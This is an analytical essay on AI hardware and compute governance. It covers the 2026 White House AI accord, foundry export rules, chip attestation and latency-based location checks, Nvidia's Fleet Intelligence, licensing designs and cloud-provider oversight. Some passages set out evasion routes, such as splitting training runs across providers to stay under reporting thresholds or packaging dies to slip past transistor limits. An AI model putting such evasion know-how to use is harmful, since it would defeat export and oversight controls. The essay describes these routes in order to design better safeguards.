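The AI industry's most prominent common commitment has fewer means of enforcement than either INPO or the card networks. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists their commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an external auditor will assess it independently, and a board committee will oversee both.

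Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no offence, no fine and no power to block a model, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explains. A company that breaks its promise therefore risks mainly its reputation and the goodwill of the White House. Ordinary law might still apply. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, but it would have to prove deception. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. The legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall objects that companies can decide for themselves what counts as safety, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

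At a later meeting with officials, on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as a merchant's card-security assessor. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of these steps.

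The accord sets no standard for hardware, even though Nvidia signed it. Its four commitments concern AI models, which Nvidia also trains, and none of them covers the security of Nvidia's accelerators, who buys them or where they end up. The heads of AMD and Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, none of which signed, together own about as much AI compute as Google and Meta, which did.

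### What AI hardware firms have and lack

There are few enough AI hardware firms to set up a body like INPO, but they have much less reason to. A reactor owner pays when another owner has an accident. If a smuggled Nvidia chip helps someone train a dangerous model, Nvidia has already received its money and AMD has lost nothing. In the calculation above, a company would save almost nothing by inspecting the others. A disaster might change this by turning the public against every AI company, as Three Mile Island threatened to do to nuclear power. Governments could also create a shared liability in advance, with a law that made all owners of large AI data centres contribute to compensation after a catastrophe.

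Insurers are unlikely to take the lead before then. In 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, and an insurer has no reason to inspect for a risk it doesn't cover.

The power to exclude is much stronger. Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to a data centre with poor security, much as Visa can cut off a shop. Other customers would probably buy those chips, because advanced packaging is in short supply. The legal risk would be lowest if Nvidia acted alone. But turning away a well-funded customer brings Nvidia no benefit, and its lobbying to sell the H200 in China suggests that it wants more customers.

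Large buyers are a more promising source of pressure, at least on security, because the five largest owners of AI compute have good reasons to demand chips that protect valuable models from theft. Several chip companies already share security designs. But buyers won't press for rules against diversion, since a customer who wants smuggled chips is unlikely to ask for a tracking device. Large buyers also have little reason to demand that cloud providers report large training runs to a government, because the reports would cover their own runs.

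Peer inspection would suit data-centre security better than chip design. Most of INPO's founding members sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by showing one another how they worked. Nvidia and AMD compete for the same orders, and each would hesitate to let the other's engineers study an unreleased chip. Cloud companies also compete, but they face the same hackers and could compare defences through an independent inspector who kept their business secrets. That inspector would have INPO's influence only if a regulator had the authority to close an unsafe data centre, as the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

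How much harm a company that hasn't joined a standard could do depends on what the standard is for. Someone who wants to make a virus needs only a few pieces of DNA, which one careless company could supply. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of accelerators, so every supplier that checks its customers makes it harder to buy enough of them. Renting accelerators is more like buying DNA, because one large cloud provider that doesn't check its customers could supply the whole cluster.

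## What a standard could require of chip fabricators and chip designers

Foundries and chip designers deal with an accelerator before it reaches any reseller or data centre. A foundry can check whose design it is making and roughly how powerful the finished chip will be. A designer can give the chip features that identify it and show its approximate location. The United States has required foundries to make these checks since January 2025. Location checks are still mostly voluntary, though Nvidia has begun to require them of some customers and Congress is considering a law that would make them mandatory.

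### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights opened a Huawei AI accelerator and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) that TSMC had made. American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the Huawei part. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies at more than 2 million.

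When the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries relied heavily on what customers told them. The bureau had given them one technical warning sign: a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence. The document describes how a dishonest customer could avoid triggering it. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors still exceeded the legal performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under that transistor count and pay another company to package it into something more powerful. The foundry might have the customer's design file but no contractual right to analyse it, and even an engineer who reads such a file may struggle to tell how fast the chip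 will run.

### How the foundry rule works

The bureau responded by reversing the burden of proof. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and contract packagers have had to presume that every logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with three-dimensional transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. They need an American licence to send it anywhere unless someone rebuts that presumption. A foundry always knows which process it used, so a customer can no longer avoid the rule by understating a chip's performance.

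Taken alone, the presumption would catch millions of harmless phone and laptop processors. The rule therefore offers three ways out.

The first depends on who designed the chip. The bureau published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Apple, and a foundry may accept their statements about a chip's performance. Designers not on the list can count as "authorised" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries the rule specifies. They must have no parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. They must also agree to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes on to the bureau.

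A chip from any other designer can avoid the presumption if the foundry packages it outside the embargoed countries and confirms that the finished product contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the product has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. If an approved packaging company packages the chip instead, that company can give the same confirmation. The original list has 24 approved companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

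Nobody counts the transistors one by one. The foundry multiplies the density of its process by the area of each die and adds up the dies in the package:

transistors in package = (density × area of die 1) + (density × area of die 2) + …

Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors on a square millimetre (an invented but realistic figure). A die of 160 square millimetres then counts as 16 billion transistors, well below the limit, but two of them in one package count as 32 billion, which is above it. A customer therefore can't get under the limit by splitting a large accelerator into two smaller dies, provided somebody trustworthy does the packaging.

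Every quarter, foundries report to the bureau on their authorised designers. A report gives each designer's name, address and contact person, and the products and quantities it bought. It also includes a vetting form with questions about whether the company is genuine, whether it appears on American screening lists, and whether anything about the deal looks odd, such as a freight forwarder as the final destination or a buyer who pays too much. If any answer points to a problem, the foundry has to resolve it before going ahead.

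The rule remains in force, with a longer transition period. From 13 April 2026, designers would have kept their authorised status only if they had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A few days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. The bureau expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

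This is already a sector-wide standard with legal penalties. The bureau also relies on the concentration of chipmaking to justify putting the reporting duty on foundries. It explains that few companies can make such chips and that they can help to verify the much larger number of designers and packagers they work with.

However, the rule would be an incomplete basis for a chip registry, because its quarterly reports cover only authorised designers. Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon are on the approved list instead, so the reports leave out most of the world's AI compute. Extending them would cost little, since TSMC must know how many dies it makes for each customer, but a foundry would still not know where the finished accelerators went. The rule also can't bind a foundry that ignores American law. Huawei can turn to SMIC in China, whose output depends on the chipmaking machines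 it can get.

### Controls on chipmaking machines

SMIC has no EUV machines. It makes its most advanced chips with the previous generation of lithography, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and has to expose some layers several times to produce very fine patterns. The January 2025 rule also added controls on parts, software and technical knowledge that help DUV machines print smaller features or align layers more precisely.

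American controls on chipmaking equipment have less effect if a Chinese foundry can buy equivalent equipment from another country. The proposed MATCH Act would press allied governments, chiefly those of the Netherlands and Japan, to align their controls with American ones. If they did not do so in time, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines, on the basis that the machines contain American technology.

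The bill would support the foundry rule by slowing the growth of foundries the rule doesn't cover. Companies such as ASML would bear most of the cost because they would lose Chinese sales, and their Chinese customers would have another reason to fund domestic toolmakers. The bill could also use up goodwill needed for a wider agreement on AI hardware.

### How a chip proves its identity

A standard for designers would probably begin by requiring each chip to be uniquely identifiable, because inspectors can't trace chips they can't tell apart. A serial number on a metal case is easy to copy, but attestation is much harder to fake because the chip proves its identity with a secret that never leaves it.

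During production, the designer stores a secret number in the chip, usually in tiny fuses that nobody can rewrite. The chip derives a private key from that number, and the designer issues a certificate for the matching public key. To check the chip later, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip combines this number with a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs the result:

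reply = signature (private key; random number, software fingerprint)

The verifier uses the certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. The random number is different every time, so a cheater can't record a valid reply and reuse it later.

A valid reply shows that this key was just used to produce it and that the chip had started with this software. A regulator would need other evidence to establish where the chip is, who is using it, and whether it is training a language model or sorting photographs. Confirming a chip's identity is still useful on its own. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares identifying chips with the registers that let mobile networks refuse service to stolen phones.

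Designers have already done some of the work together. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia published the first specification of Caliptra in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs. Caliptra is an open-source circuit block that a designer can put inside a larger chip. It holds the chip's identity, checks the firmware (the built-in software that starts the chip) and signs a record of what it found. Anyone can examine the design for mistakes. But a flaw in it can still end up in many companies' chips, and each company can make its own errors when connecting the block to the rest of its chip.

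A standard that requires attestation would also need to set a minimum level of physical protection, because anyone who extracts a chip's private key can put it into another device and impersonate the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that need more research. It adds that any mechanism has to keep owners' data private and work across many different chips and network layouts. Attestation can already catch a careless reseller, but a treaty between rival governments would need stronger evidence.

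### From signal delay to distance

Location verification adds timing to attestation. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Let T be the total delay, p the time the chip spends preparing its reply, and v the speed of the signal. In the remaining time, T − p, the signal has covered the distance d twice. It may also have taken a roundabout route, so:

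d ≤ v(T − p)/2 ≤ vT/2

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10/2 = 1,000 kilometres away. A cautious verifier might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because radio links can carry signals faster than glass. The limit then becomes 1,500 kilometres.

A signal through fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds to travel from a landmark in Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away in southern China, and back. A chip that replies to the landmark within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or parts of Indonesia, and further landmarks would narrow the area.

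Timing must be much tighter for some borders. Fukuoka in Japan is less than 900 kilometres from Shanghai, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Fukuoka within 10 milliseconds could still be in China. Computing the signature makes this harder because it adds to the delay. If an honest chip takes 8 milliseconds to sign and the verifier can't safely subtract that time, the chip can seem up to 800 kilometres further away than it is.

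The method is useful because a cheat can delay the reply but can never make it travel faster than light. A smuggler in China who routes the signal through a proxy in Singapore only adds delay. IAPS warns about dark fibre, which is private cable that avoids the congestion of the ordinary internet. It can fool a system that estimates a chip's position from typical internet delays, because the reply arrives sooner than it would over an ordinary connection. It can't defeat a limit based on the speed of light through a straight fibre.

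A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because the chip may be in a forbidden country, the network may be congested, or the cable may take a long detour. A verifier would repeat the test and keep the fastest result. If the replies remain slow or stop, somebody has to find out why. A chip that is switched off can't reply, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a reseller could easily divert them.

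IAPS distinguishes between locating a chip anywhere in the world and showing only that it is not in a restricted country. It considers the second task feasible soon and the capability worth adding to chips as early as possible. A regulator could not use either capability to learn who is renting the chip, so identifying the renter is up to the cloud provider.

### CSET's preferred system

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen make the most thorough comparison of the options so far in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They assessed whether physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the delay method, which they call ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*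 that the rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 3–100 m | A cheat can fake the signal for about $200; reception is poor indoors | IAPS |
| Mobile masts and wifi | About 50–500 m | Relies on insecure networks and usually needs an added antenna | IAPS |
| Signal delay | About 10–1,000 km | Needs many secure, well-placed landmark servers | IAPS |
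| Video inspection | The room on camera | The owner can stage the video or generate it with AI | IAPS |
| Physical inspection | The individual chip | Never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings in CSET's simulations | Tavenner |

GPS is by far the most precise form of geolocation in the table, but it is a poor choice when the owner has a reason to lie about location.

CSET recommends a central system in which one body would know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and would report any chip that seemed to be elsewhere. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each owner had to report instead, a smuggler who acquired a chip would be responsible for reporting it. A third party certified by the bureau would run the landmark and reporting servers, so that chip sellers would not be checking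 their own customers. Inspectors would visit sites that gave suspicious results.

The authors suggest phasing in these requirements. Regulators would first set a goal and let companies choose and test their own methods of meeting it. As regulators learned what works, they would decide whether to make one method compulsory.

They conclude that location verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that "significant shortcomings" reduce its net value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

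### Why the cost estimates differ

IAPS estimated that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost of its system "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds considerably higher. CSET simulated over 10 million scenarios and modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find.

The two studies estimate the costs of different systems. The IAPS figure is for a software-only system that would help show that chips are not in restricted countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it as the possible cost of rolling out a firmware update. CSET's plan needs an independent operator, records of each chip's successive owners, and inspectors to investigate leads.

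Follow-up visits alone could exceed the IAPS budget. If exported accelerators sat in 1,000 data centres, 5% of these gave unexplained results each year, and an overseas inspection cost $20,000 (all invented figures), the 50 visits would cost $1 million a year. The system would be much cheaper without them, but smugglers would soon learn that a slow reply has no consequences.

Even several million dollars a year would be small compared with Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $200 billion in 2025. It is harder to say how much enforcement the money would buy. Pings were at least as cost-effective as physical inspections in every scenario CSET simulated, but they could still miss most diverted chips.

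### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill would require advanced accelerators, and computers containing them, to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. According to CSIS, these could include export certificates, software that authenticates the chip, and regular location checks through a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the bill does not prescribe how to verify location.

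The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Feldgoise still called it a proposal in the interview Tavenner published at the end of October 2026.

Transformer reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, objected to the tracking requirements in a joint letter. Joseph Hoefer (2025) makes the wider case against the bill in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, arguing that honest companies would bear the cost of untested systems and false alarms, while smugglers with shell companies and complicated financing would carry on. He also points out that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases.

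Hoefer is right about the user, but his point about smugglers is weaker because the bill addresses one of their specific tricks. A shell company can show perfect documents for a data centre in Malaysia, but it can't make a chip in Shenzhen respond to a Malaysian landmark server within a few milliseconds. The burden on honest firms depends on how many false alarms the system produces, which only a large trial would show.

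Technical difficulty is not the main obstacle. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who supports the bill, said in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Nvidia has said that its GPUs can gather the data, according to Transformer, but it has resisted endorsing the bill.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has since built its own location service. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an early version that Nvidia had demonstrated privately. This version estimated a chip's position from the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers, and customers could choose whether to install it. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) presented it as a way to monitor and optimise large numbers of GPUs.

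Customers install a small open-source program on their servers. It reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, but it can't change any settings. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and that the two newer generations also support attestation, which lets hardware prove its identity. A software requirement can cover chips already in use only if they have this capability.

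While the tool was optional, it could do little against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). Earlier in 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings better access to scarce chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

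On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require some neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, and created the post of chief compliance officer. Huang was due to answer questions in Congress that week about how Nvidia's chips had reached China.

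Under political pressure, Nvidia has therefore started to use its power to exclude customers, but its commitment is still loose. TecnoAndroid found no timetable and no precise method for checking location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company had disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for customers that fail to comply. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, less than 4% of the number Nvidia sold in 2024 alone.

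Nvidia also runs the service that checks its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET wants to remove by having a third party do the checking. Nvidia already vouches for some customers. Huang, for example, said that Nvidia had counted every GPU at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion. A standard could keep Nvidia's software but have an independent operator run the landmark servers and keep the records. It could also apply the same requirement to AMD and other exporters, so that customers could not avoid the checks by changing supplier.

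A chip designer might accept location checks more readily if it gained access to new markets in return. IAPS argues that reliable checks could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to make the checks work, just as DuPont had a commercial reason to support limits on CFCs.

### Backdoors and privacy

Nvidia has objected to building "backdoors" (hidden ways into a system), "kill switches" (ways for an outsider to disable it) or "spyware" into its chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give Americans access to secure systems, and Nvidia denies that they could.

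Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill requires none of these things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a block on use outside a permitted area). A ping needs only a signed reply, and Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a GPU off. Its code is open, so customers can check what it does.

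This answers the objection about kill switches well, but it is less complete on general security. Any program that a regulator makes compulsory gives attackers a common target, and Hoefer warns that a worldwide database of chip locations would be valuable to an enemy. He also believes that someone cheating could easily route pings through proxies. Proxies would defeat a system that relies on internet addresses, but they only add to the delay that a distance check measures. The database is the more serious worry, and a regulator could reduce the danger by storing only the country where each chip should be and whether it passed its test.

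The privacy objection depends on which data leave the data center. Signal delay reveals a rough distance but nothing about the customer's models or files. IAPS stresses that the mechanism lets owners make claims that others can verify, and does not let a regulator spy on them at will. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, because Nvidia also sells it as a maintenance tool. Jacobs writes that it tracks power use, temperature, memory traffic and how busy each GPU is. Someone with access to these records might be able to tell when a company had begun a large training run.

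A standard can avoid most of this problem by requiring only identity, software version and signal delay, which are enough to check a chip's location. A cloud company that wants help with overheating GPUs can choose to share the rest of the data with Nvidia.

### Licences to operate a chip

Some researchers want chips that stop working, or work badly, unless they have permission to run. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip shuts down if it can't verify its location, much as some printers reject ink cartridges from another region. In a milder version, the chip would keep working but exchange data with other chips more slowly. A single GPU would remain useful, but a cluster of thousands would become much worse at training a large model.

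James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a related design called offline licensing. A regulator signs a digital licence that allows a particular chip a limited amount of use. The chip's firmware checks the signature, tracks use and disables the chip when the licence runs out. The owner must then apply for another licence, which the regulator can refuse if the owner has broken the rules. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can deliver the licence as a file. Petrie thinks that a firmware update could add offline licensing to chips with common security features, and that Nvidia's H100 appears to have these features.

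Offline licensing would eventually stop an unlicensed chip from computing, whereas a smuggled chip that never responds to a location check keeps running. Licensing could also support an agreement between governments on large training runs, if each licence allowed only a set amount of computing. But Petrie concedes that an attacker with physical access could defeat a firmware-only version, although doing so reliably for thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive.

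A regulator that can refuse a chip's licence can also shut down computers in a hospital or a rival country. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and an attack that stopped the regulator from issuing licences could halt data centres across the world as their existing ones expired. Foreign governments would have good reason to buy from Huawei instead. The Chip Security Act avoids these dangers by excluding kill switches and geofencing from its requirements, but a smuggled chip would then keep working until an inspector found it.

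## What a standard could require of cloud providers

A data-centre owner, unlike a chip designer, knows who is renting an accelerator, because it has a contract with the user and bills them. It can also close the account. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should use cloud providers to enforce rules on AI developers. They compare the providers to banks, which must watch for money laundering, and airlines, which check passengers' identities and turn some away.

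### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

Cloud providers already do much of the security work, including guarding the buildings, updating the firmware and keeping customers' systems apart. Each customer looks after its own passwords, staff and software. One assessment is that these measures protect a careful customer against most opportunistic criminals, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. A standard could therefore require stronger protection wherever a leading model is trained or run, much as American data centres must take special precautions with health and defence data.

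Record keeping means storing who each customer is and how much computing power it used. If a model later caused harm, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained it. A provider would normally share the records only when a law or a warrant required it.

Verification takes more effort. Suppose developers must report large training runs, and one tells its provider that it is training several small models. The provider would compare that statement with how the developer used the chips and refer any mismatch to the regulator.

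A provider can enforce a rule by slowing or stopping a customer's work, or by closing the account. A law could also bar providers from starting a very large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Closing an account is easy, but providers cannot yet block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. They found that providers already collect most of the information these roles need.

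| Information | What it can show | Already collected? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether chips are working on the same job | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
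| Activity inside each chip | How many operations it performed | By some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model | What the customer is building | No | Not applicable |

Training a large model leaves a recognisable pattern in these records. Tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular ways, with little traffic to the internet. Software that researchers trained to recognise such patterns distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

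Heim and colleagues warn that commercial data centres are more varied than that dataset, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable training runs. Software that is right 95% of the time would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, then checking their answers with the software.

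Training has also become harder to recognise because developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Producing those answers looks much like running a finished model for the public.

A provider can't tell from any of these measurements whether the training data included viral genomes, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. Confidential computing might eventually help. The chip hides the customer's program and data, even from the provider, and signs a statement about one fact that the customer agrees to reveal. Nvidia's H100 has the necessary hardware, but in 2024 nobody had yet shown that the method works for this purpose in an operating data centre.

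### Counting to 10²⁶

The number of operations in a rental is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Take an example from Heim and colleagues, in which a customer rents 60,000 H100s for 90 days and achieves 34% utilisation. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds:

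60,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

The rental exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in several American rules. Heim and colleagues write that reaching this threshold takes roughly 60,000 chips, but by this calculation about 38,000 would be enough.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its own bills, and the peak speed from the chip's specifications. Only the utilisation is uncertain. Assuming 100% gives an upper limit on the number of operations a customer could have run. That limit is below 10²⁶ for any customer using fewer than 13,000 H100s for 90 days, so the provider can ignore those customers and look more closely at the few that remain. A rule also has to define what counts as an operation, because an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

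Now suppose the customer rents 30,000 chips from each of two providers. Each provider counts 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, so neither reports anything. The customer could also stay below the threshold at each provider by using all 60,000 chips at one for 45 days, saving the half-trained model, and finishing the training at another. The second method is easier because chips at two companies don't have to exchange data during training.

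Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also record the rate of computing. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A customer that used two providers one after the other would run at 2.0 × 10¹⁹ and exceed that rate at both, but if it used them at the same time, it would run at only 1.0 × 10¹⁹ at each and stay below it. Detecting both patterns requires someone to combine the providers' records, which takes a common format and a reliable way to recognise the same customer under different company names. Criminals use a similar method, called structuring, when they split a large payment into small ones to avoid automatic reports by banks.

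### What thresholds are for

Regulators can use a threshold to decide where to look. It can't show that a model is dangerous, but it means nearly all cloud customers don't have to answer questions about their work.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners to report computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Counted in 16-bit operations, the cluster threshold is about 101,000 H100s, so the 60,000-chip cluster in the example would have fallen below it. Heim and colleagues noted at the time that this threshold would miss some clusters capable of training a frontier model.

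President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but computing thresholds remain in other laws. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵. Both laws place duties on developers, and neither requires a cloud provider to check the developer's count.

The figure of 10²⁶ operations has also become less selective. At 34% utilisation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could together perform that many operations in two days. A threshold for cloud providers would need regular review, which is simple if the provider reports chips and hours and the regulator applies the current limit.

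### Identity checks and the AI Diffusion rule

The US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies in January 2024. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, find out who ultimately owned it, and report any that trained certain powerful models.

The proposal was too broad because it covered foreigners renting a single ordinary server, which critics said would harm privacy and American providers' business without stopping hackers. It was also too narrow because it left out American customers, although a model trained by an American company can be just as dangerous. Heim and colleagues would check only customers that use very large amounts of compute, wherever they come from. There are few of these, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly, as banks do with high-risk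 clients. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reporting duty.

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which offered access to chips in return for better security at foreign data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures would get the large clusters needed to train advanced models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Close allies had almost unrestricted access, China and other countries under an American arms embargo had none, and dozens in between, including India, Poland and Israel, faced national limits.

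A company from the middle group could avoid its country's limit by becoming a "validated end user". It could then obtain more than six times the computing power that the limit allowed the whole country. In return, it had to meet demanding requirements, including security controls modelled on those for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. Companies with worldwide authorisation also had to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries.

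This rule came closer than any other American rule to a security standard for data centres, and the reward gave companies a commercial reason to meet it. But the national limits angered chip companies and friendly governments. In May 2025, shortly before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead warned that training a model for a Chinese company was now a sign of possible military use, and that a foreign cloud provider that did such training could be put on a trade blacklist.

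### From shipping chips to renting them

Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but it seemed they could rent them abroad. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the text didn't specify whether this included chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia while a Chinese company used them over the internet.

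The Remote Access Security Act would extend US export control law to the remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). It had not become law by November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

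Meanwhile, BIS added cloud conditions to other rules. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires the buyer to have "rigorous" KYC procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access. The version first released by the Federal Register also requires the exporter to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries in its application.

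In May 2026, BIS guidance confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence to receive advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5*, 2026). But it let honest data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice" (BIS, 2026).

### The November 2026 rule

That notice came six months later. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 applies to data centres anywhere in the world that use controlled chips. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading shipment limits by renting computing power in third countries. It concerns customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

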